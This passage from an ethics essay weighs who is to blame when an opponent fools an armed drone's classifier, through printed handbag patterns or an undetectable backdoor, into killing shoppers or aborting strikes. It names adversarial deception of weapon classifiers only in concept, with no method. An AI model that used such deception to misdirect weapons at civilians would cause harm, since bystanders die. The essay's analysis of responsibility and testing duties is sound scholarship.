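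Someone might object that another person's wrongdoing often shifts the blame. Few people would hold a driver who left his car unlocked responsible for a murder the thief later committed with it. But they would blame someone who left a loaded gun in a playground, because the danger of misuse is what makes leaving it there wrong. An armed drone is more like the gun, and its deployer has more warning than the person who left the gun, because an enemy in war can be expected to look for ways to misuse it.

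The opponent who sells the handbags acts worse in one respect than the commander who uses shields. The commander's plan succeeds if the pilot holds his fire and the family lives, while the opponent's plan succeeds only if the drones fire on the market. An opponent who only wanted the drones to waste munitions could say that it did not need anyone to die, but it still chose a trick that works by drawing fire onto shoppers.

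Diverting a weapon can be justified even if it kills civilians. Suppose a defender can jam ten drones heading for a headquarters in a crowded district, where they would probably kill 40 residents, and expects the diverted drones to kill one person in the surrounding farmland. Many people would think the defender right to jam them if it had no safer way to stop them, even though the person in the farmland was otherwise in no danger. The same reasoning could justify some deceptions of a classifier, but not selling the handbags, because that moves the danger from soldiers to shoppers.

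An opponent could also trick a weapon into detecting civilians who are not there. Kwik imagines a weapon that aborts its strike because it falsely detects dozens of civilians on the roof of the opponent's compound. His first instinct is that this is not human shielding, because it endangers no real civilians, though he accepts that one could argue otherwise. He compares it to spreading a false rumour that families live beside an arms depot. As with false ambulances, the danger to civilians would come later, if deployers stopped trusting such detections.

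### A weakness that the deployer knew about

Kwik points out that we would blame a tank crew that killed shoppers because it believed a fake radio order. Nobody can see what is wrong with the handbag pattern, so we should examine the deployer's decision to launch a weapon that could be fooled in this way.

Suppose testers report on Monday that certain printed patterns make the classifier label ordinary objects as rifles, and that retraining will take three weeks. On Tuesday the deployer sends the drones to the bridge beside the market. It doesn't want anyone in the market to die, but it has taken a risk it could have reduced by having an operator confirm every "rifle" near the crowd or by defending the bridge with soldiers. If the opponent uses the patterns to make the drones kill shoppers, the deployer shares the blame, and the opponent is no less to blame. The same launch against a column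 in empty desert could be justified, because the trick would probably waste munitions at worst.

If the deployer had no report of the specific flaw, it knew only that an enemy can fool almost any trained classifier. Like knowing a weapon's error rate, this general knowledge makes the deployer responsible for the risk it took, so it had to test for weaknesses and be cautious near crowds. If it skipped the tests, it could not fairly excuse itself by saying it had never heard of the flaw. It would have a strong excuse if it had tested thoroughly and supervised its drones near a crowded market, but an enemy still deceived them through an undetectable backdoor.

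How people assign blame also affects what each side does next. If they blame only the deployer, the opponent gains twice from the handbags, because the column crosses the bridge and public anger grounds the drones. If they blame only the opponent, the deployer has less reason to pay for testing or to keep a person in charge near crowds. The law on human shields has the same problem, and accepts that an army that respects civilians will sometimes lose an advantage to one that exploits them. That disadvantage may be smaller with deceived weapons, because a deployer can keep its drones away from markets until its engineers fix the flaw, whereas a pilot cannot remove the family from the roof by changing his aircraft. The opponent will meanwhile be looking for another flaw.
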